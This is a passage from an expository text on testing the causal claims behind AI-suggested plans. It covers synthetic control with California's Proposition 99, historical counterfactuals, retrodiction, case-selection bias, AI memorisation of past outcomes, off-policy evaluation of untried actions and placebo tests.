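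4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the gap in each later year t, which is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ.

With three possible comparison regions and earlier waits as the only items to match, the result might be:

| Average wait in weeks | Weight | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Two years after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged region | | 20 | 22 | 21 | 17 |
| Region P | 0.25 | 26 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
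| Region Q | 0.75 | 18 | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Region R | 0 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 34 |
| Weighted average | | 20 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

The weighted average matches the merged region in all three earlier years and is then 20 weeks, so the estimated effect is a three-week cut. A comparison with region Q alone, the most similar single case, would have given an estimated cut of one week. A plain average of all three regions would have given nine weeks, mostly because P and R always had longer waits.

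The restrictions on the weights keep the comparison within the range of what actually happened in other regions. If the merged region had started with a 12-week wait, no permitted weights could have reproduced it, and the planners would have seen the poor fit before seeing any result. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor. They also warn that averaging very different places can mislead. A mixture of a remote rural region and a crowded city may not behave like a medium-sized town, so it is safer to start with regions that already resemble the merged one.

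A match on past waits can also account for some traits that nobody recorded. Abadie and colleagues assume that the outcome without the action follows

Yᵢₜ(0) = δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ,

where δₜ is a change common to every region, Zᵢ stands for recorded traits, μᵢ for unrecorded ones and εᵢₜ for chance. The effects of the traits, θₜ and λₜ, can vary from year to year. Difference-in-differences requires λₜ to stay constant, so that subtracting one year from another removes the hidden trait. Synthetic control relies instead on a long history. If a hidden trait pushed waits up in some years and down in others, a mixture that tracks the merged region through all of them probably has about the same amount of that trait.

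Three years are far too few for this argument, because a large donor pool will usually contain some mixture that fits three numbers by luck. Even a long match, like a long record of parallel trends, does not rule out error from a trait that starts to matter only after the decision, such as crowding in an epidemic.

### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988 Californians passed Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for health education and anti-smoking advertising. It also prompted many local bans on smoking in public places. Abadie and colleagues estimated its effect on the number of packs sold per person, using data from 1970 to 2000. They excluded four states that had introduced large tobacco-control programmes and seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. That left 38 states in the donor pool.

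The calculation gave weight to only five of them: Utah (33.4%), Nevada (23.4%), Montana (19.9%), Colorado (16.4%) and Connecticut (6.9%). This mixture matched California's earlier sales much better than the average state did:

| Packs sold per person | California | Weighted mixture | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

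The mixture also came close on cigarette prices, beer drinking and the share of people aged 15 to 24. It did not match on income, which was about a quarter higher in California, because income added little to the prediction of cigarette sales once the other items were included.

After 1988, cigarette sales fell much faster in California than in the mixture. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person a year from 1989 to 2000, or about 25%, and reached 26 packs in 2000. Abadie and colleagues estimated an effect of 24 packs by 1997, while an earlier regression by Fichtenberg and Glantz had estimated about 14. Part of the difference is probably due to the earlier study comparing California with the rest of the country, including states that had since copied its programme.

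Abadie and colleagues applied the method to each of the other 38 states as though that state had passed Proposition 99, to see how often it produces a gap this large where there was no programme. Some states were impossible to match. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the pool, so its mixture typically missed by almost 60 packs even before 1989, while California's missed by less than two. A large gap after 1988 therefore means little by itself, so the researchers divided each state's average squared gap after the programme by its average squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39. *Synthetic Control in Stata*, an interactive rerun of the analysis, also ranks California first, with or without the poorly matched states.

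If the state that got the programme had been picked at random, California would have had a 1 in 39 chance (2.6%) of ranking first even if the programme did nothing. But California's voters chose the programme, and a state that votes to tax cigarettes may already be turning against smoking. The close match over 19 years makes it less likely that a long-standing difference explains the gap, but attitudes that changed in 1988 could still have contributed. Sales data also miss smuggled cigarettes, which would make the effect look too large, though Abadie and colleagues judge that smuggling would have had to be massive to account for their result. The effect would look too small if the campaign also changed attitudes in the comparison states.

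Few one-off decisions have 38 possible comparisons. If a merged region were compared with nine others, it would have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first by luck. With the three in the earlier table, the chance would be 1 in 4. The ranking could not give stronger evidence than that, however large the gap.

### Imagining the same case without the action

Some decisions may have no usable comparison. Historians then often describe how the same events would have unfolded without the decision. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that anyone who claims to know the cause of a single event must either add real cases or imagine one. In statistics, the degrees of freedom are the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. One case and one cause give −1, so the case alone cannot support any conclusion about the cause.

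Fearon illustrates the choice with the "cult of the offensive", a belief among European leaders before 1914 that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. A researcher could test whether this belief helped cause the First World War by checking, across many international disputes, whether those in which leaders held it escalated more often. Stephen Van Evera instead imagined the crisis of 1914 with leaders who understood the strength of defence. He argued that they would have felt less pressure to mobilise, and that Austria's quarrel with Serbia would probably have stayed minor. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies would have left states unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could have made smaller wars more likely.

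Real cases may differ in some cause that nobody has listed, while an imagined case is only as good as the reasoning behind it and has no standard error. Fearon adds that this reasoning must draw on principles other than the hypothesis under test. If the planners use the concept to estimate that waits would have been 20 weeks without the merger, they cannot then cite the three-week saving as evidence for the concept.

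Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging such arguments, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses one by one. The planners could apply them like this:

| Criterion | What it requires | The merger |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows | The board rejects the merger, and the wait is 20 weeks two years later |
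| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit together and fit the change | If the board had no money for a merger, it had none for extra surgeons either |
| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few established facts as possible | One board member votes the other way |
| Theoretical consistency | The reasoning must fit established theory | Queues grow when demand exceeds capacity |
| Statistical consistency | It must fit established statistical findings | Waits grow no faster than they usually do in such regions |
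| Projectability | The same reasoning must make predictions that hold in other real cases | Sharing surgeons leads to cancelled operations elsewhere too |

In the best-known dispute over logical consistency, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars could have built railways too. Virmajoki replies that we can remove one thing from history without explaining its absence. If a bacteria culture doubles every hour and contains 4,000 cells, we can say that 8,000 cells would have become 16,000 in an hour. This works because the doubling rule does not depend on where the extra cells came from. Fogel's argument required a theory of which inventions would appear, so Elster's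 objection stands.

A small change to history does not guarantee a different result. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, observes that a few ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president in 2001, but that whether he would have invaded Iraq is a separate question. Frank Harvey concluded that Gore probably would have. According to Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, Harvey's general advice is to compare what happened with two imagined worlds, one where the result changes and one where it does not. The planners should therefore argue both that waits would have stayed at 20 weeks without a merger and that they would not have fallen to 17.

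Events may also return to their original course after a different decision. If the board had voted against the merger, a budget crisis might have forced one a year later. Escalation in Vietnam might likewise have happened without the 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, which is often described as a cause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along. Predictions that depend on long chains of events are also unreliable because, as Levy notes, the probabilities of the steps multiply. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of being right throughout.

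Scholars disagree about which alternatives they may imagine. The historian Niall Ferguson accepts only those that people at the time considered and recorded. Levy finds this too strict because some records are lost and some people were afraid to write anything down. An AI-taught concept may be valuable because it points to an option that nobody had thought of, and Ferguson's rule would exclude every such option. Levy allows some of them but asks why people overlooked them. If the board ignored an option because it could not afford it, imagining that the board chose it means changing much more of history than one vote.

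Even good criteria leave room for bias. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought could produce the counterfactuals it favoured. This doesn't trouble Virmajoki, because a range of imagined histories shows what different theories allow. Collecting rival histories is therefore useful for exploring what might have happened, but they can count as evidence for a concept only if something in the real world favours one over another.

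### Forecasting evidence that nobody has uncovered

An account of the past also implies claims about documents nobody has read yet. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction about such evidence a retrodiction. Historians already make retrodictions without saying so. One concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had stopped causing trouble by 1940, but archives later showed that the two governments went on arguing about them for decades. If the historian had written down what the files would contain, others could have learned something from the error about how such judgements go wrong.

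Gill and colleagues suggest four ways to do this. A historian can add specific predictions to an article, or publish a report before visiting an archive. Researchers can also search older books for claims that new evidence has since settled. Finally, organisers who have seen the documents can hold a tournament for contestants who have not. In each case the forecaster should say how confident she is. Some archives make this easier by announcing what they will release and when. Britain's National Archives, for example, holds back many government papers for 20 years.

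The planners could make two kinds of retrodiction. In one, they might predict that unexamined staff rotas from unmerged regions will show that at least a fifth of cancelled operations were called off because the surgeon was needed at the other hospital. This would test the concept's explanation for long waits at twinned hospitals, but not whether merging the hospitals helps, because a merger might leave the rotas just as chaotic. Gill and colleagues likewise distinguish retrodiction, which concerns facts, from reasoning about histories that never happened.

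The planners would learn more by retrodicting waiting times in a region that kept its twinned hospitals apart and never published its figures. Forecasting those figures from the region's earlier records would test the concept's prediction for the option their own agency rejected. One correct forecast would be weak evidence, so they would need forecasts for several such regions.

We have little reason to expect these forecasts to be very accurate. Gill and colleagues cite a study of the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which social scientists forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation no better than ordinary Americans. Some evidence will also never come to light. But a forecast made before the files open at least prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that we knew the outcome all along.

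### Who decides which cases are alike

People who have learned a concept tend to use it to judge which cases are similar. Planners who think in terms of twinned hospitals may accept another region as a good match because its hospitals are twinned, and overlook that its population is growing twice as fast. The comparison then assumes that twinning is what matters, when it should test that assumption.

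As with labelling patients, the danger is greatest with borderline cases whose outcomes everybody knows. Suppose waits fell after two of four earlier mergers that were clearly twinned, two of four that clearly were not, and two of four borderline ones. If a planner counts the two borderline successes as twinned and the two borderline failures as not, twinning will seem to double the success rate, from two in six to four in six.

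Expertise does not prevent this. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past, but welcomed such claims when they excused a failed forecast. Observers who strongly preferred simple, settled answers did both more often.

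The agency can have different people make the two judgements that the planner combined. One person decides which hospitals were twinned, using a written rule such as "at least 30% of surgeons worked at both" and records from before each decision. Other people, who have never learned the concept, decide which regions are similar, using a list of traits that somebody else drew up. None of them sees the waiting times after the decisions. If planners and outsiders choose different comparison regions, the agency should report the results for both choices. A benefit that appears only with the planners' choice probably comes from how they judged similarity.

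### Favourable examples

Planners might also ask the AI system for historical cases that resemble their own. The system can supply a few, but it may have picked them because they fit the concept. Famous mergers are also more likely to appear in its training data, and people write more about spectacular successes and failures than about ordinary results.

Selection like this can make a decision appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the merger doesn't change waits, 20 regions could serve as comparisons, and chance typically makes their waits rise or fall by about two weeks. In the three regions with the largest increases, waits will rise by 2.9 weeks on average. An agency that sees only those three will conclude that its merger saved nearly three weeks, almost exactly what the concept predicted.

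Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, note that random sampling rarely works when researchers need only a few cases, so they have to choose them deliberately. In simulations, Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that some rules for selecting cases were much more reliable than others.

The agency should write down its selection rule before anyone looks at results. The rule might be to list every region with two general hospitals less than 30 kilometres apart and at least ten years of recorded waits, then choose the five whose earlier waits were closest to the agency's own. The AI system can help search for regions that meet the rule, as long as staff check the list against an official register for omissions. Synthetic control makes it easier to keep results from influencing the comparison, because the weights depend only on information from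 before the decision. A colleague can keep the later figures in a separate file until the weights are final.

### Outcomes the AI system already knew

Even if outcomes are hidden from the people coding the cases, the AI system that taught the concept may have been trained on every published account of the 12 earlier mergers. It may have arrived at the concept partly because the concept fits those mergers. Blind coders would then find an excellent fit, but this would not test whether the concept predicts outcomes that didn't shape it.

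If waits fell after six of 12 mergers, those six are one of 924 possible sets of six. Among 1,000 traits that were unrelated to waits and each marked six mergers, about one on average would mark exactly the six where waits fell. A system that considered all 1,000 could therefore find a trait that fit every past merger but didn't help predict the next one.

Even with names and dates removed from a case file, the system might recognise a merger from the size of the hospitals and the order of events. Staff can ask it to identify each disguised case, then discard the ones it names. But knowledge of an outcome can affect an answer even when the system cannot name the case, and disguising a file does not change a concept that already reflects the outcome.

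Decisions whose results appeared after the system's training data ended are better to use. Suppose there are six later mergers, three between twinned hospitals and three between others, and waits fall after exactly three of the six. If twinning were irrelevant, those three would be the twinned pairs only one time in 20. Six new mergers could therefore provide real evidence, even though a perfect record on 12 old ones provides almost none.

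Staff need to check when the system's training data ended, which may be well before or after the date given in a product announcement, and whether later updates added newer material. They should also turn off its web search. They can then compare its accuracy on cases from before and after the training data ended. If it correctly predicts 18 of 20 older outcomes but only 11 of 20 newer ones, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Its success on the older cases may have come from memorized outcomes, although mergers may also have changed.

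Using later cases means waiting for results. A merger approved today will take two years to produce two years of figures, and by then the agency may have a newer AI system that has seen them. The agency can therefore save the concept's written definition now, along with its forecasts for every merger under discussion in the country, including those that boards later reject. For earlier evidence, it can use old regions whose figures were kept on paper and never published, since neither the planners nor the AI system can have seen them.

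## When nobody has ever taken the action

All these comparisons require that somebody has taken the action. Suppose the AI system now suggests that a nurse visit each fragile patient every day for the first week at home, and the concept predicts that only 3% of them will then return to hospital. No agency has made more than three visits to such a patient, so there are no past cases to reweight and no other region to compare.

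Plans that go beyond human expertise are especially likely to depend on untried actions. When people have often tried an action, they usually have some idea of what it does, so an AI system has less to teach them about it. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result may also favour untried actions, much as the sepsis policies favoured minimal treatment for the sickest patients, who had rarely received it.

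Rules can also keep an action out of the records. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show an ad outside set criteria. In other cases, each action has been taken before, but not in that sequence. If doctors choose among 25 treatments at each of five steps, there are nearly 10 million possible sequences, so even a hospital that has used every treatment many times will have tried very few of them.

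### Why more records do not help

Reweighting divides by the propensity, which is zero for an action that nobody could have taken. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a new drug. The hospital has no outcomes for the drug, so no off-policy method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it.

A larger file would not change this. A million records of patients with one, two or three visits would be equally probable whether the return rate with seven visits were 3%, 30% or 100%, so they cannot change the odds between those values.

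An action can be missing from the records without having a propensity of zero. If none of 1,000 patients got seven visits, the propensity could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of this size would include no such patient. A larger sample might include a few. But if a rule limits nurses to three visits, the propensity is zero and no sample will include any.

### Where the estimate comes from

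Software may return a number anyway. With no matching patients, the plain weighted estimate gives a return rate of 0%, which looks like a perfect result. The self-normalised version divides zero by zero.

An outcome model is more likely to mislead people because its answer looks reasonable. Suppose nurses drew lots to decide who got one, two or three visits, and 15%, 13% and 11% of those patients returned. At least four accounts fit these results:

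| What extra visits do | 1 visit | 2 visits | 3 visits | 7 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one removes 2 points | 15% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Each one removes about 14% of the remaining risk | 15% | 12.8% | 11% | 5.9% |
| They stop helping after the third | 15% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| After the third they tire patients out, and each adds 2 points | 15% | 13% | 11% | 19% |

An analyst who fits a straight line will get 3%, as the concept predicted, but only because she assumed that the line continues. With 1,000 patients at each number of visits, her estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 points. With 100,000 at each, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and it would be just as small even if the true rate were 19%.

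A doubly robust estimate has the same problem, because its correction is zero when no patient has had seven visits. Tamano notes that the bias then depends on how wrong the model is about the actions nobody took.

### Staying close to what people have tried

The agency can begin with the smaller claim that three visits lead to fewer returns than one, which its records support without a new assumption. But this claim may leave out whatever was new in the AI system's plan, and treating three visits as a stand-in for seven assumes that the four additional visits make no difference.

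If the agency wants to say something about seven visits, it can replace the model's single prediction with a range. The width of the range depends on what the agency assumes about visits beyond the third:

| Assumption | Possible return rate with seven visits |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Extra visits never do harm | 0% to 11% |
| Each extra visit changes the rate by at most 3 points | 0% to 23% |
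| Each extra visit changes the rate by at most 2 points | 3% to 19% |
| Each changes it by at most 2 points and never does harm | 3% to 11% |
| None does harm, and each helps at most half as much as the one before | 9.1% to 11% |

Suppose four more visits are worth the nurses' time only if they cut the return rate by at least 5 points. Under the last assumption, the visits could cut it by no more than 1.9 points, so the agency could reject the plan without trying it. Under the other assumptions, the plan might or might not be worthwhile.

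Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this kind of limit across kinds of case. Write m(x) for the average outcome of an action among cases of kind x. They assume that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where d measures how different two kinds of case are and L sets how fast the outcome can change. Suppose nurses visit only patients who live within 30 kilometres, and 16% of those living right at that limit return. If the rate changes by at most 0.2 points per kilometre, then between 12% and 20% of visited patients 50 kilometres away would return. Should those patients make up a tenth of the total, and 15% of the rest return, visiting everyone would give an overall rate between 14.7% and 15.5%. Without the smoothness assumption, the range would run from 13.5% to 23.5%.

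Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with different values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the measure of difference, because the records cannot show whether outcomes change smoothly beyond the last observed case. In *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derive ranges for sequences of decisions that may have unrecorded confounders as well as missing overlap.

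Smoothness is a poor assumption if the concept predicts a sudden change. For example, the concept might be that visits work only when they are daily, because a single missed day gives an infection time to take hold. Anyone who assumes that each visit makes a small difference has rejected that concept before testing it. In the chess puzzle, moving one pawn by one square decided whether giving up the queen would win or lose.

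When a rule excludes patients because of their present condition, Tamano proposes using an earlier measurement of it. Suppose nurses visit only patients who score at least 60 on the day they leave hospital. Among patients who scored 58 on admission, some later reached 60 and got a visit, while others did not. Visited and unvisited patients therefore overlap in admission score, though not in discharge score. The method uses the visited patients to correct the outcome model, and assumes that the model's error does not vary with discharge score among patients with the same admission score and the same action. It cannot correct predictions about seven visits, because no patient has had seven.

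### Testing the claim link by link

An action that nobody has ever taken may work through steps that have happened separately. Suppose that, according to the concept, fragile patients return to hospital because they take their medicines incorrectly, and daily visits help by correcting this. The claim then has two steps: daily visits lead patients to take their medicines correctly, and taking them correctly keeps patients out of hospital.

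Nobody has visited fragile patients daily, but nurses do visit some people with diabetes every day to give insulin. Suppose a trial of those visits found that 95% of the patients took all their other medicines correctly. Suppose also that a trial of automatic pill dispensers among fragile patients implies a return rate of 5% if they take their medicines correctly and 29% if they do not. With A for the number of visits and X for whether the patient takes her medicines correctly,

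E[Y | do(A = 7)] = Σₓ P(X = x | do(A = 7)) × E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 29% = 6.2%.

This would be a real improvement on the 11% return rate with three visits, but the drop is only 4.8 points, not the 8 that the concept predicted. The agency can check the calculation against what it already knows. If the explanation is right, about 58% of patients with one visit should be taking their medicines correctly, 67% with two and 75% with three, because those shares produce the recorded return rates of 15%, 13% and 11%.

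The calculation also assumes that:

- Visits affect returns only through medicines. A nurse might also notice an infected wound, or bring an infection with her.
- Daily visits would change fragile patients' behaviour as much as they changed that of people with diabetes.
- Taking medicines correctly has the same effect whether a nurse or a dispenser brings it about.
- The patients whose behaviour changes benefit as much as the average patient. Those who need a daily reminder may have dementia, for example, and their medicines may do less to keep them at home.

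Link-by-link tests are often better at exposing a mistake than at showing how large an effect is. If daily visits didn't help people with diabetes take their medicine, that would cast serious doubt on the concept's explanation, although the visits might still help in some other way.

### Trying it on a small scale

The most direct solution is to give a few patients seven visits. If the agency picks 50 fragile patients at random for this, the concept predicts one or two returns, while the account in which visits stop helping after the third predicts five or six. Exactly one return would raise the odds of the concept over that account by a factor of about 18.

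The agency can also work up to seven visits gradually. Suppose it tries four first and 9% of patients return. If each added visit changes that rate by at most 2 points, the range for seven visits narrows from 3–19% to 3–15%. The agency can stop if the fourth visit does harm.

A small trial is a good guide to a large program only if the action works the same way at both scales. Fifty patients need 350 visits, which the agency's best nurses might manage without giving up other work. A thousand patients need 7,000, so the agency might have to close its clinic or hire people with less experience. A small trial can also miss rare harms. If none of the 50 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Some actions, such as merging two hospitals, can't be tried on a small scale.

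### Asking experts to supply the missing outcomes

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. For example, a doctor reads the file of a patient who made three visits and estimates her chance of returning if she had made seven. Researchers call this a counterfactual annotation. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that even a correct annotation can distort the analysts' own estimate if they add it to the data as an ordinary record.

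In their example there are two equally common kinds of case. The outcome is always 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, whichever action anyone takes, so every policy has a true value of 1/2. The records contain one case of each kind, and both got the old action. The analyst wants to evaluate a policy that takes a new action in the first kind of case and the old action in the second. An expert correctly says that the new action would have led to an outcome of 1 in the first case, and the analyst adds this as a third record:

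| Record | Kind of case | Action | Outcome | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | First | Old | 1 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Expert's guess | First | New | 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 2 |
| Real | Second | Old | 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2/3. The guess was correct, but adding it made the first kind of case look twice as common as the second.

To repair this, Tang and Wiens make the real record and the guess share the weight of one case. Give the real record a share α and the guess a share 1 − α. The first case then contributes

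α × (0/α) × 1 + (1 − α) × (1/(1 − α)) × 1 = 1,

and the second contributes 0, so the average is 1/2, as it should be.

The repair keeps the mix of cases right but does not correct bad guesses. If the expert had said 0.6 instead of 1, the estimate would have been 0.3 for any α. Tang and Wiens prove that, when an action is absent from the records, the annotators' average error, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action, is added in full to the estimate.

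Another test of the method used a sepsis simulator with outcomes between −1 and 1. The typical error of the estimates fell from 0.113 without annotations to 0.013 with ideal ones. It was 0.070 when the annotations described what would happen if later treatment followed the doctors' usual policy instead of the new one. A program produced the annotations, so the experiment doesn't show how well real doctors would annotate.

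Real outcomes can correct biased guesses if people have sometimes taken the action. Mandyam and colleagues use the guesses only to fit the outcome model, then correct the model with weighted real outcomes, as in an ordinary doubly robust estimate. With known propensities, the result is right on average even if the guesses are biased. Using the guesses in the correction as well reintroduces their bias.

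### Which guesses are worth paying for

Experts' time is expensive. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a fixed budget between accurate, expensive sources and cheap, unreliable ones. They consider cases where real outcomes can correct the bias from bad guesses, so those guesses only make the estimate noisier.

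For one action in one kind of case, their formula implies that a very large batch of guesses is better than none only if

ε² < (1 − b) × σ² / n,

where ε is the average error of the guesses, b the propensity, σ² the variance of the real outcomes and n the number of real outcomes available to fit the model. Suppose the propensity is 10% and 11% of patients return. With four real outcomes, the guesses can be wrong by almost 15 points on average and still help. With 100, they must be within about 3 points.

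A handful of guesses is sometimes best, because the first few reduce noise while later ones mostly add bias. Mixing sources can help when one tends to guess too high and another too low. Compared with using no annotations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a simulated clinic and by 10.77% in an education dataset annotated by language models.

Their guarantee holds only if every action being judged had some chance of being taken, so it does not cover seven visits. The agency would also struggle to apply the formula, which requires knowing how wrong each source is. The researchers estimated this from a pilot sample with real outcomes for the same action, but there are no real outcomes for seven visits.

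Language models can supply guesses more cheaply than doctors. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after a different dose from the one they had received. A fixed formula then scored each level, giving full marks to those in the normal range. This splits the claim into two links, from dose to level and from level to score. The second link is true by definition, so the study did not test whether a normal level helped the patient.

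The researchers first checked the models' predictions for the doses that patients had actually received. They then used records of patients on low doses, together with the models' predictions, to estimate the average score of patients on high doses. The best predictions cut the typical error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. This kind of test is useful because somebody knows the results of the hidden action. But doctors have given high doses of potassium for decades, and the models' training data presumably described the effects. Newer models would probably do better on the same test, but their training data can't include the results of an action that nobody has taken.

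### When the guess comes from the concept

Suppose the agency asks 20 nurses who have learned the concept what percentage of patients would return after seven visits. They all say 3%, because that is what the concept predicts. Their answers produce an estimate of 3% with almost no spread. This result shows only that the nurses learned the concept well, even though the concept appears to have passed a test.

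The same thing happens if the AI system that taught the concept supplies the guesses. Using a different AI system helps only partly, because it may have learned from the same books and make the same mistakes. Tang and Wiens point out that annotators don't need to know which policy is being evaluated, and not knowing makes them less likely to favour it. But nurses who believe the concept will use it in their guesses whether or not they know what the analyst is testing.

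The agency should therefore ask people who have never learned the concept. If they say 10% on average, the gap shows that the concept makes a distinctive prediction, but not which answer is right. To judge how much weight to give each group, staff can mix in questions about care that patients really received, hide the outcomes, and score the answers.

### Simulators that records can refute

An AI system might support its prediction with a digital twin, a program that imitates a particular machine, patient or process and simulates how it would respond to different actions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) ask what we can learn from ordinary records about whether such a program is right.

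Nobody can certify the simulator from records alone. If some patients did not get a treatment, many different sets of potential outcomes would produce the same records, and the simulator could match one set while another was true. Certifying it would also require an assumption, such as that there are no unrecorded confounders.

But records can prove the simulator wrong without that assumption. Suppose 60% of fragile patients got three visits and 10% of those returned, which is 6% of all fragile patients. If every fragile patient had got three visits, at least that 6% would have returned, so a prediction of 4% must be wrong, apart from chance error. At most, the remaining 40% would all have returned too, so a prediction above 46% would also be wrong. Nobody got seven visits, so the same reasoning allows any return rate from 0% to 100%, and the records can't rule out any prediction.

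Cornish and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used data from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,094 patients with sepsis, and tested 1,442 hypotheses about averages in particular groups after particular treatments. They rejected at least one hypothesis for each of 10 physiological quantities. For blood chloride, they rejected 24 of 94. Pulse's predictions were consistently too low for skin temperature and too high for blood sodium.

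Simply comparing the simulator with patients who got the same treatment could have been misleading, because it ignores confounding. For blood bicarbonate, the simulator looked close to the records in one case but failed the test, and in another it looked further off but passed.

A developer can use a failed test to find out which part of the simulator to fix. The agency can use it as grounds for caution, since there is little reason to trust a simulator about seven visits if it is wrong about three. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, especially if few patients got the treatment and the range was wide.

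### When success carries over

Correct predictions about tried actions support a prediction about an untried one only if the rival accounts would have got the tried actions wrong. The four accounts of extra visits make almost identical predictions for one, two and three visits, so success there is no reason to prefer the concept to any of them. A fourth visit would be more informative, because the accounts predict return rates of 9%, 9.4%, 11% and 13%. The first two would still be nearly impossible to tell apart, even though one predicts twice as many returns as the other after seven visits.

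The agency can also test the method on an action it already has data for, by removing every patient with three visits from the file and checking whether the method predicts their return rate from the remaining patients. If the method fails, the agency should not trust its prediction for seven visits. Even if it passes, it has extrapolated by only one visit, and the plan needs it to extrapolate by four.

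AlphaZero could judge moves that no grandmaster would have considered because it had practised such moves in games against itself, under rules that never change. An AI system that has learned about home visits from old records has had no comparable practice with daily visits.

Its forecasts of other first attempts would be more relevant if people wrote them down beforehand. If 16 of 20 such forecasts came true, that would be some reason to trust the next one. But people tend to try the safest new ideas first, and daily visits may differ more from past practice than any of those 20 actions did.

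Planners also tend to choose the plan with the best forecast. If ten untried plans are equally good and the forecasts are typically wrong by 3 points in either direction, the plan that looks best will seem about 4.6 points better than it is. An agency that can try several plans on a small scale should therefore include some with less favorable forecasts, and judge the AI system on its forecasts for every plan it tries.

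## Checking whether a hidden difference explains the result

When staff have taken both actions many times, the agency has real outcomes for each. But patients who got visits may still differ from the others in some way that nobody recorded. In the records of 1,000 past fragile patients, with severity left out, 90 of the 500 visited patients returned to hospital (18%), as did 120 of the 500 unvisited ones (24%). At least three accounts fit these figures exactly:

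| Account | Return rate if nobody got a visit | Return rate if everybody did | Effect of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups were alike | 24% | 18% | −6 points |
| Nurses favoured sicker patients | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| Nurses favoured healthier patients, and visits do nothing | 21% | 21% | none |

Staff can't use records of this kind to decide between the three, however many records they have. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, call the assumption that researchers have measured every confounder "untestable". Staff can still look for traces of a hidden difference and calculate how large one would have to be to change their decision.

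### Looking for an effect where there can't be one

In a placebo test, researchers repeat their analysis somewhere the true effect is known to be zero. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), this is the most widely used of the extra analyses that economists run to support a main result. Epidemiologists use the term "negative control" for the substituted outcome or action. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe sorted 110 placebo tests from political science journals by whether researchers had changed the outcome, the action or the population. The agency could try all three kinds of test.

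It could use emergency admissions in the year before the hospital stay as a placebo outcome, since a later visit can't have affected them. Suppose 36% of the visited patients had such an admission, compared with 24% of the unvisited ones. That gap is more than four times its standard error, so the visited patients were probably sicker to begin with.

A placebo action is one that staff choose for similar reasons but can't affect the outcome. For example, discharge staff might also book hearing tests two months ahead, giving sicker patients priority. A test that hasn't happened yet can't keep anyone out of hospital in the first 30 days. If patients with a booking return more often than those without, the booking probably reflects illness that the records miss. Staff should make this comparison separately among visited and unvisited patients. Otherwise, if the same people tend to get both services,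 a real effect of visits could look like an effect of hearing tests.

A placebo population is a group in which the action could not have worked. If nurses went on strike just after discharge staff had marked some of the month's patients for visits, none of them got one. Any difference in return rates between marked and unmarked patients that month must have come from something other than visits.

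Eggers and his co-authors draw many of their examples from a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. In the country's 2014 election, areas with a better signal for Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties. But Russia might have placed its transmitters near people who already supported it. Areas with a better signal for Russian sports channels did not vote this way, and the news signal made no difference among people who watched by satellite. Both results support the original finding. The satellite test is less convincing because satellite owners may be richer and more mobile, and any hidden difference might be weaker among them.

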